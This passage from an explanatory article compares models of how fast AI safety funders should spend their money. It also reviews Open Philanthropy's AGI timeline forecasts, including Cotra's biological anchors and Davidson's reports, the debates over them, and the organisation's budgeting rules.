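| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 8% | 5% |

It is unclear whether 5% is the actual result for the last case, because Cook and Corlouer give 6.5% and 9% for it elsewhere in the same text. They also give both 6% and 8% for a hard problem with a 2040 median.

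A harder problem raises spending when AGI is expected soon and lowers it when AGI is expected much later, probably because of the S-shaped curve. On an easy problem, a funder soon gets past the steep part of the curve and can save some money in case AGI comes late. On a hard problem with a median AGI date of 2030, preparedness doesn't get past the steep part in time, so the funder gains little by saving. With a 2050 median, the same funder can let the money grow for years and try to get past the steep part later.

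Nearly all of these rates are far above the rate at which funders were spending in 2022. Cook and Corlouer estimate that AI safety funders spent at most 3% of their money a year. Open Philanthropy spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion available for all causes. That is nearly 3% of its AI money if it intended a sixth of the total for AI, or 4.5% if it intended a tenth. Nobody had set aside a separate AI fund, so any estimate of the rate depends on a guess about how much of the total the funder would choose to spend on AI.

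The comparison also depends on the growth rate. On Cook and Corlouer's growth path, a funder who gives 12% a year, the rate for the middle case in the table, would still have about a fifth more money in 2030 than in 2022.

That growth rate was soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the movement, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Without his money, the movement's wealth had grown by about 6% a year since 2015. Allocating 15% of the remaining $15.3 billion to AI risk gives $2.3 billion instead of $4 billion. In the model, a smaller fund and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, although it stays above 3% even at 5% growth. Losing the money matters more than adjusting the rate, because halving the starting money reduces U from 0.317 to 0.219, a bigger change than almost any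 improvement in timing would make.

Getting the timing right brings a gain that varies a great deal from case to case. The table compares the best schedule with spending 4% a year forever:

| Median for AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

Cook and Corlouer summarize the gain as 15% to 50% in most cases, which is more than their own figures support. In their discussion, they give about 30% for the middle case instead of 14.9%. Compared with spending exactly what the fund earns each year, the gain is usually only 5% to 15%. A funder whose median AGI date is 2050 and who faces a hard problem would lose almost nothing by ignoring the model.

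In November 2022, Cook and Corlouer added a simulation that may be more useful to a funder than the nine cases. It draws nearly every input at random from a range, including the AGI date, and looks for a policy that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. Cook and Corlouer caution that they ran few samples, but the results suggest that a funder who is unsure about most of the inputs should spend far less than 30% a year. The best constant rate is not far above their highest estimate of what funders were already spending.

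### Why the two models disagree

With AGI about a decade away, donors in Dickens's model spend 5% a year, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's spends 25% to 35%. Much of the gap arises because people who survive AGI can use unspent money in Dickens's model, whereas Cook and Corlouer's gives that money no value. In a version that Dickens discarded, unspent money also had no value, and donors spent much faster.

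The models also differ in how much research rapid spending buys. In Dickens's model, donors can buy any amount of research in one decade at the same unit price, so they lose nothing by waiting and then buying a lot. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a year's spending has to increase tenfold to double that year's research. The funder therefore does better by spreading the work over many years, which means starting immediately if the median AGI date is 2030. The rising price of influence is another reason to spend early.

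Higher growth also makes a given spending rate easier to sustain, but it does not explain most of the gap. With 8.5% growth, a curvature of 0.7, a constant hazard and the same 2% discount, the simple formula gives about 12% a year for a 2030 median, 5% for 2040 and 3% for 2050. The rates for a problem of medium difficulty are two to three and a half times as high. The difference has to come from the parts that the simple formula lacks, chiefly the S-shaped curve and the behaviour of influence, and nobody has data on those parts.

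### Objections to the model

Trammell, whose work on patient giving assumes that donors respond to one another, reviewed the model soon after it came out. He thought that its general approach was sound for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were serious enough to make the numbers unreliable.

One mistake is in an optional part of the model, a warning period before AGI in which research has an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. Because the exponents differ, the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. Counted in millions, spending of $100 million a year produces about 4.0 units of research before the warning and 1.3 after it, so early money looks three times as productive. Counted in single dollars, the same spending produces 251 units before and 2.5 after, so early money looks a hundred times as productive. Cook accepted the point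 and proposed using the same exponent in both periods, with a multiplier for the difference. The error doesn't affect the nine main cases, which include no warning period, and the simulation already uses the same exponents before and after the warning.

Trammell's other main objection is that no funder controls the whole budget. If one funder speeds up, others may slow down or move to different causes, and AI companies may cut their own safety spending. The funder then has to predict how everyone else will react, which soon becomes too complicated to calculate. Cook replied that people who fund this work share a goal, and that their grants probably do little to change how much AI companies spend on safety. He had begun the project with a narrower field in mind, preventing suffering on an enormous scale, which had only one large funder. His reply is less convincing now than it was in 2022,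 because the OpenAI Foundation and many Anthropic employees also have money to give.

Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it counts only the research the funder pays for. This omission is harmless if universities, companies and governments produce little research, but if they produce a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also leaves out the possibilities that AI tools make safety research cheaper and that grants delay AGI, for instance by helping to pass laws that slow development.

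The shape of the returns is also a guess. The exponents stay the same from year to year, although funders in 2022 seemed to lack good projects and people to vet them, and might later have more of both. No grant in the model does harm, but a real funder that lowered its standards enough to spend a third of the fund each year could pay for careless work or give the field a reputation for waste.

Cook chose values for all of the model's inputs, about forty in total, and reports having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". His 90% range for the research exponent is 0.1 to 0.6. Doubling a year's spending produces 7% more research at the low end and 52% more at the high end. A funder who doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth has little reason to prefer spending 30% to spending 10% based on the model alone.

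Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to Dickens's labour version. The funder has a growing stock of assets, such as skills, trust and money, and can convert them into direct work that loses about 40% of its usefulness each year. The funder converts 5% to 10% of the stock each year if the median AGI date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. In every case, conversion peaks after the most likely year for AGI. This happens because the stock's growth rate starts at 40% a year, and waiting looks attractive while the stock grows faster than the chance of AGI declines. One reader wondered whether such an odd result counted against the model.

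### The cost of spending out too early

A funder whose median forecast for AGI is 2030 has to consider the 50% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. For example, a funder with $4 billion earning 8.5% a year could give away 30% of the fund each year, or 10%.

| | 30% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in the first year | $1,200 million | $400 million |
| Grants in the eighth year | $220 million | $360 million |
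| Total given in eight years | $4,777 million | $3,037 million |
| Left after eight years | $577 million (14%) | $3,544 million (89%) |

The fast funder has given 57% more, but its lead in research is much smaller. If each year's research output rises with spending to the power of 0.3, as in Cook and Corlouer's equation, and no research goes out of date, the fast funder is 39% ahead after one year, 26% after four and 11% after eight. Most of the extra money went out in the first few years, when the fund was already giving so much that more money added little.

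If AGI still hasn't come and the fast funder now slows to 10% a year, the other fund produces more research every year from then on because it is six times as large. Its total research catches up a little over ten years after the start, and after sixteen years the fast funder is 15% behind. On Cook and Corlouer's forecasts, the chance that AGI arrives within the first ten years is 63% with a 2030 median, 30% with a 2040 median and 14% with a 2050 median. The case for spending fast therefore depends on a fairly confident belief in early AGI, at least if the money buys only research.

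An exponent closer to 1 would favour the fast funder more, because large early grants would then achieve nearly as much per dollar as small ones. Faster growth would leave more money at the end. On Cook and Corlouer's growth path, which starts at 20%, giving away 30% a year leaves about 25% of the fund after eight years instead of 14%.

These figures do not account for the effect of falling grants on grantees' staff. Grants from the fast fund fall by more than four fifths in seven years, and a slowdown to 10% in the ninth year would cut them to $58 million. Organisations that grew to match the early budget would have to dismiss most of their staff, and some of those people would leave the field for good. New donors could fill the gap, but a funder who counts on them has to forecast how much others will give as well as when AGI will arrive.

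Underspending also has a downside, but it is harder to see because no organisation has to close. If AGI arrives after four years, the slow funder will have supported about a fifth less research than the fast one and will still have $3.8 billion unspent.

### Keeping money for a warning period

A funder could try to avoid both errors by saving until AGI is obviously close and then spending quickly. Cook and Corlouer test this idea with an optional warning period, which they call a fire alarm. When it starts, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money before then.

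Their standard warning lasts six months, which is their guess at how long a cautious company could hold back a finished AGI before a less careful rival caught up, with a plausible range of one month to two years. The funder can spend only 10% of the fund in that time, because some assets will be hard to sell quickly, payments take time, and the funder can't be sure the warning is real.

The six-month warning increases U by 36% compared with no warning. A one-year warning in which the funder can spend 20% of the money increases it by 56%. The warning also raises spending in the years before it, which Cook and Corlouer did not expect. They suspect that the warning works like extra starting money, by letting the funder reach the steep part of the success curve.

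Both gains depend on the exponents that Trammell criticised, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Oddly, the research exponent of 0.05 also implies that spending $400 million a year during the warning produces only 35% more research than spending $1 million a year. A large reserve would therefore add little to a tiny one. The gain would come from having some people ready to act, and a funder can pay to prepare them years ahead.

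Cook and Corlouer expect last-minute money to buy so little because the best work may take place inside secure laboratories that outsiders can't enter, and because people who think AGI is months away may not care much about a salary. But by then everyone would know what kind of system they had to make safe, and a funder could carry out a plan prepared in advance and take risks with its reputation that would be foolish in ordinary times.

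The model also assumes the funder learns the arrival date with certainty, but a real funder may see only ambiguous signs over several years. That funder may never act if they wait for certainty, and would empty the reserve early if they treated each new AI system as the signal.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

The newest argument for saving is that money will buy more in the final period than ever before, the opposite of Cook and Corlouer's view. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, published by their research group Forethought, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do AI research themselves and progress becomes extremely fast. A donor could then hire millions of AI systems as researchers instead of searching for a few talented people. MacAskill and Davidson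 also think that investments in AI could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and they reject the idea that money has no use after AGI.

Saving a dollar does more good than granting it now if the product of three numbers is more than one: the factor by which the dollar grows, the chance that the donor can still use it, and the good a later dollar does relative to one today. With tenfold growth and a 50% chance that the money remains usable, a later dollar has to do more than a fifth as much good as one today. With hundredfold growth and the same chance, it has to do more than a fiftieth as much. The result depends heavily on the growth estimate, and otherwise on whether a donor can buy useful AI labour before the important decisions have been made.

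MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might give about 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), Carol N, writing for the funding platform Manifund, argues for 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, when the reply appeared, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and Carol N's to 9% to 15%. Both writers take very short timelines seriously, so their disagreement has little to do with the AGI date.

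Carol N points out that other future donors have already invested in AI, and their money will multiply too. In her example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold gain, the $10 billion will be added to about $1 trillion a year from everyone else, and the donor's share will fall from 50% to 1%. This is a decisive reason to give now only if the good a donor does depends on that share. If AI labour makes possible more useful work than even $1 trillion a year can fund, the donor loses much less by waiting.

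Her other arguments concern things that take time regardless of budget. New organisations have to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and funders learn from the results of their earlier grants. In *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a discussion aimed at people who own shares in AI companies, one participant similarly argues that donors will be wiser in a year mainly because of what they and others will have done by then. MacAskill shares some of this worry, and the Forethought discussion concedes that the case for waiting might fail if good philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up.

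Some safety work also takes time that hiring more researchers can't shorten, such as a growing season. In a comment on Carol N's post, the user Denkenberger gives the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger also expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same comment thread, rejects saving outright. He argues that by the time the investments pay off, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding, and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. Carol N traces this disagreement to what the money is for. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, the future could be anywhere from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes matters more than preventing extinction. Much of that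 steering could happen during or after the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses how donors might spend money even after AI far surpasses humans. Leftover money is worth little to a funder concerned mainly with extinction, as in Cook and Corlouer's equations, but to MacAskill it may be worth more than anything the donor could buy today, and his schedule is even slower than Dickens's.

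*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for acting early in an intelligence explosion. It presents an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power during that period between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Safety knowledge lowers the risk at every later step, so with the model's standard inputs the company should do more of its safety work near the beginning. Early safety work that takes computing power from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. The model covers a company's computing power, not a charity's savings, and it doesn't show whether a donor should save before the explosion starts. It suggests that a donor who does save for that period should plan to spend the money in its first months, which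 requires having projects ready.

Saving also exposes the donor to the stock market. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reports a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% lowers a fund's expected value by only 8%, which matters little to someone hoping for a tenfold gain. The timing of the loss matters more, because a crash would probably mean that AI progress had slowed and AGI was further away, which is when a funder needs savings to last. Another respondent suggests that safety funding would be worth much less in such a world, which would make the loss less harmful. A funder who saves because AGI might come late has good reason to keep that part of the money out of AI shares, but would then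 give up the returns on which MacAskill's argument relies.

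## The timeline forecasts that funders paid for

Every spending schedule above starts from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote three long reports forecasting this. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains that the organisation was funding research and policy work on AI risk and wanted to anticipate how advanced AI would develop. Such a report usually took more than a year, including a lengthy expert review.

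Ajeya Cotra wrote the first of these forecasts and shared it in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked readers not to spread its graphs widely, because many of the numbers were still changing and the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report still became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

### The six biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI model. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, learns by processing a huge number of examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. The cost of training depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for clues about how many operations training one would take.

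One clue is the amount of computation a brain does in a human lifetime. Cotra estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24, only ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II. But AI models need far more practice than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore multiplied the figure by 1,000. She also gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since some company would probably have built the model already if those amounts were enough. These two changes raised the median to 10^28.

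The estimate based on evolution is at the other extreme. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm, which does about 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 operations.

Three more anchors start from the size of the brain. They assume that a transformative model would do ten times as many operations a second as a brain and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, in line with the networks of 2020. The computation it needs is then:

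operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds here are seconds of experience, so a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets through a thousand of them in one second of real time. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, and Cotra estimated that relationship from existing networks.

Cotra was least sure about the seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that answers customer-service calls might get useful feedback within seconds or minutes, while one that has to learn new skills over several months might need examples that last for months. She used three ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and a year. At 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, her median of 3 × 10^34 operations corresponds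 to roughly 10^14 examples.

The genome anchor assumes the same brain-sized computation and long examples but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The reasoning is that evolution searched for compact genomes that could build large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
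| Lifetime | Learning as a child does, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, examples of several years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
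| Evolution | Repeating the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, but could see how someone else might put that chance near one third.

### From computation to a date

Cotra converts these amounts into dates using three trends, which Epoch AI describes in a guide to her report. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run, which Cotra assumed would be $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

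A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 operations. If better algorithms have halved the requirement every two years since 2020, training a transformative model still takes about 5 × 10^33 operations, 13 million times as many. Together, the three trends shrink that gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so the training run becomes affordable after 17 years, in 2042.

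If only the speed of algorithmic progress changes, so that the requirement falls to a third each year, the gap is smaller in 2025 and shrinks 5.6-fold a year, which moves the date to 2032. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the original date by only about 2.4 years, because that error does not compound every year as an error in a trend does.

The limit on algorithmic progress matters too. If algorithms can cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, both versions reach that limit before the training run becomes affordable. Both then give 2043, so correcting the speed alone doesn't change the date.

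For her final forecast, Cotra multiplied each anchor's chance of being affordable by a given year by the anchor's weight, then added up the results. The forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. With the same median and a constant hazard rate, the chance by 2030 would have been about 20%, so a funder who read only the median could easily have overestimated the probability Cotra gave to the 2020s.

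She thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it probably understated the chance in the long term, because researchers would have time to find cheaper methods.

The framework can also be run with other people's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those of superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) in a forecasting tournament. They disagreed with her substantially about hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 turned out to be much closer to actual spending.

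### Forecasting AGI from the history of research alone

Davidson's 2021 report deliberately used much less information. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson then calculated the probability that person should assign to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

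The method adapts a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If AGI had a 1 in X chance of arriving in the first year of research, then after n years without it, the chance that it arrives within the next m years is:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's own rule sets X at 2. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI is 16/81, or 20%. Davidson rejected this version because it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. He thought 1 in 300 was a better first-year chance, based partly on ambitious technologies that other scientific fields have tried to build. That gives 16/379, or 4%.

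The field was growing quickly, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Counting researchers' work raises the estimate to 8%, and counting computation raises it to 15%. Davidson combined these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs that seemed reasonable gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

The decades without AGI since 1956 lowered these numbers surprisingly little. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%, someone would have to believe that in 1956 AGI already looked hundreds or thousands of years away.

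Cotra's forecast for 2100 was 78% and Davidson's was 20%, but their forecasts for 2036 were close. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives Cotra's figure for that year as a little over 10%. A funder planning the next fifteen years would have learned much the same from both reports. The reports also answered slightly different questions. Davidson imagined a person in isolation who had no evidence about how close AI had come, which Cotra's biological anchors try to measure.

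In 2021, Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work, published his own estimate that the probability of transformative AI was 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He called Cotra's method the best available but less trustworthy than a model of how a disease spreads, and suspected that its dates were too late. Training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, and he found it hard to rule out that somebody would find a much cheaper way. He still kept his dates close to hers because he preferred to be cautious about extraordinary claims.

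### AI that speeds up its own development

Cotra assumed that the trends would continue at much the same pace however capable AI became. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, dropped that assumption and modeled AI as doing a growing share of the research that improves AI.

In the report, Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of it. The report measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

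If people did all the research, crossing that gap would take about twelve years. Once AI automates part of the work, each advance makes the next come sooner, and the time falls to about five years. Davidson then varied all the inputs, including how much easier AI research might be to automate than other work, and the median fell to three years. There was a 10% chance of it taking less than ten months and a 10% chance of it taking more than twelve years.

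A funder who is saving money for a warning period would find it hard to miss AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work. Under the median forecast, though, the funder would then have only three years to spend the money. Davidson also expected AGI to lead to AI far beyond human ability in less than a year.

Using the same estimates of the computation AGI would need, Davidson's 2023 model put the median date at 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors model. The date was earlier partly because Davidson allowed for faster research, more spending on the largest training run, and the possibility that running huge numbers of AI systems could make up for weaknesses in each one.

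### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the biological anchors in 2021. He argued that brains and computers work too differently for the amount of computation in a brain to show how much an AI needs. He also expected somebody to invent a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, paraphrases a further complaint that people keep producing estimates that put AGI about thirty years away, and that another such estimate will appear two years before AGI arrives.

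Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra expected, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) argued that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would arrive through one enormous training run. His Cold Takes essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits. Training a giant model by trial and error is an unusually wasteful way to build AI, so the year when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive.

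An upper limit of 2050 is a good answer to people who thought AGI was centuries away, but it is also compatible with AGI in 2028.

The argument resumed in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, in which Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of promoting badly mistaken timelines and basing its funding on them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the biological anchors were "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches". He thought the forecast had predicted too late a date mainly because it left out AI's contribution to AI research, and that Open Philanthropy had itself corrected this with Davidson's second report.

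Shah thought the weakest step was Cotra's guess at how much less efficient an AI model would be than a brain, which was based partly on comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts. This works only if the gap between technology and nature is similar across fields, and the evidence for that came from an eight-page document. Shah would have trusted it more if somebody had compared many more inventions and checked whether the gap was also similar in 1950 or 2000. He still thought the method was more informative about how close AGI was than people's own intuitions.

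Another participant questioned whether it is enough for an argument to be the best available, since a detailed model can be clearer than any other and still be so unlikely to be right that it should barely change anyone's mind. Shah agreed in principle but gave the framework a "medium" chance of being broadly sound, and much of the dispute is about that chance. Yudkowsky put it close to zero and said he would have preferred an honest "I don't know".

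Funders can't decide how much to spend just by admitting ignorance, though, and Yudkowsky had hinted at dates himself. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. One participant in the thread read this and a later remark as implying a median of 2028 to 2030. The participant gave a 55% chance that AI capable of replacing humanity would arrive before 2037, which would make Yudkowsky's median closer than Cotra's.

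### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. By early 2026, Alexander no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to a single input, Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. According to data from Epoch AI, they became about 200% more efficient each year, or three times as efficient. That difference moved the example above from 2042 to 2032.

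Her estimate relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous early one, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her reasoning was reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress. The bigger problem was the 16-month figure she started from, which is an improvement of only 68% a year. Progress tends to be slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and AlexNet's task had become easy.

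Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this long before the forecast failed, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised her for using single values for uncertain trends. If she had used ranges, the model would have given more probability to very early dates.

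The anchors did better. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The extensive work on genomes and worms, and much of the controversy about them, therefore had little effect on the forecast date. Cotra's expectations for spending and hardware prices were also close to what happened.

In 2025, the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's 2023 model and got a median of 2030. Alexander regards this as encouraging for forecasters, because only some of the model's inputs needed correcting and its structure did not. The evidence for that is limited so far, because the corrected date matches what many people in the field believed in 2026 but can't be checked until AGI arrives. Alexander also thinks that Yudkowsky was roughly right to expect AGI before the 2050s, although the new method he had predicted hadn't appeared.

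### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Karnofsky's revision was larger than Cotra's. In the December 2025 thread, he put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by about 2031 and conceded that his earlier timelines might count as bad. He added that few people had made comparably specific forecasts that turned out better. He also denied that a poor forecast necessarily leads to poor decisions, a claim that depends on what Open Philanthropy did with its money.

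The AI Futures Project, the scenario group from Tallinn's 2025 funding round, had by then published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people that year. One of its members explained in the thread that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, not a confident prediction. The most likely year can come well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over several later decades, so a funder who read the title as a median would have planned for too little time.

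By February 2026, Alexander put the range of serious opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, apart from people who expected existing methods to fail. Some timelines became shorter during the year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

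The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026).

The simple spending formula, with η = 1 so that the spending rate equals the hazard rate, shows how much these differences could matter.

| Forecast | Year of 50% chance | Years away at the time | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
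| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 30 | 2.3% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 2060 | 39 | 1.8% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 18 | 3.9% |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | About 2031 | 5 to 6 | 12% to 14% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 | 13 to 14 | 5% |

Karnofsky's change of mind alone would multiply the rate by about seven. The comparison is rough because the forecasts concern different events. Erdil's date is for when AI automates every job, and transformative AI could arrive before that.

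Erdil's forecast also puts more probability on the next few years than its median suggests. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A constant hazard rate with a median of 2040 would give only about 10% by then.

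## How Open Philanthropy set its AI safety budget

Open Philanthropy had a spending rule five years before Cotra finished her forecast, and the rule had nothing to do with AI. GiveWell, which then ran Open Philanthropy jointly with Good Ventures, described the rule in *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Staff would recommend grants worth up to 5% a year of all the money Moskovitz and Tuna had available to give. They chose 5% for two reasons. It was the legal minimum for private foundations, which made it a recognisable mark of slow giving, although most of the couple's money was personal wealth that the law didn't cover. It was also roughly the return the couple could expect after inflation, so giving at that rate would keep their capital about level.

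Within the 5%, a grant had to look clearly better than giving the same amount in cash to some of the world's poorest people. Staff reasoned that they could always give away billions that way later, so anything worse wasn't worth funding now. They expected the percentage to rise as they learned more and hired more people. "Peak giving" would come once the organisation reached full capacity, at a rate that would use up the fortune within the couple's lifetimes.

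In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) expected staff to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants that year, up from less than $20 million the year before. That total was still well below the 5% ceiling.

### The 2016 revision

Karnofsky kept the 5% but changed his mind about what saved money would be worth. He asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning a dollar that the organisation saves now and gives away at the very end. In 2015 the answer had been about as much as a cash transfer. A year later he could imagine four ways for it to do five times as much good as GiveWell's top charities, which GiveWell rated at three to seven times as cost-effective as cash:

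- The far future might matter much more than he had assumed.
- Helping animals might matter much more.
- An outstanding cause, such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, might turn out to need billions of dollars.
- Something nobody had thought of might turn up.

If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Multiplying 0.34 by five gives 1.7, so saving a dollar looked better than giving it to the top charities immediately.

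Karnofsky therefore saw AI as a reason to save. He had found few opportunities so far, but thought that in several years transformative AI might look much closer and there might be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund. He called his view of the last dollar a "very tentative, unstable guess" and didn't want budgets to change every time it did. The organisation would reconsider the split between causes about once a year, keep to its decision in between and cut any cause's budget slowly, so that grantees could plan. He was less concerned about raising budgets quickly, because total giving was below target.

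### What a 10% chance could justify

Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that Karnofsky based the 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years partly on how fast AI was progressing at the time. A participant in the thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes Karnofsky as writing in 2016 that, without this belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but he would not have planned to give it such a high priority.

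The estimate determined how AI ranked against other causes, but it gives little guidance on how fast to spend. A 10% chance over twenty years is a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year, which implies a spending rate of 0.5% under the simple spending formula with η = 1. Even so, 0.5% of a $10 billion fortune is $50 million a year, which would have been a great deal of money for a field with almost no other funders. A donor's spending rate is therefore a poor measure of how seriously they take the problem, because a very rich donor can transform a small field by spending a tiny share of their fortune.

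Karnofsky also planned for much earlier dates. In the December 2025 thread, he recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing the most important things in each case. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to motivate urgent action.

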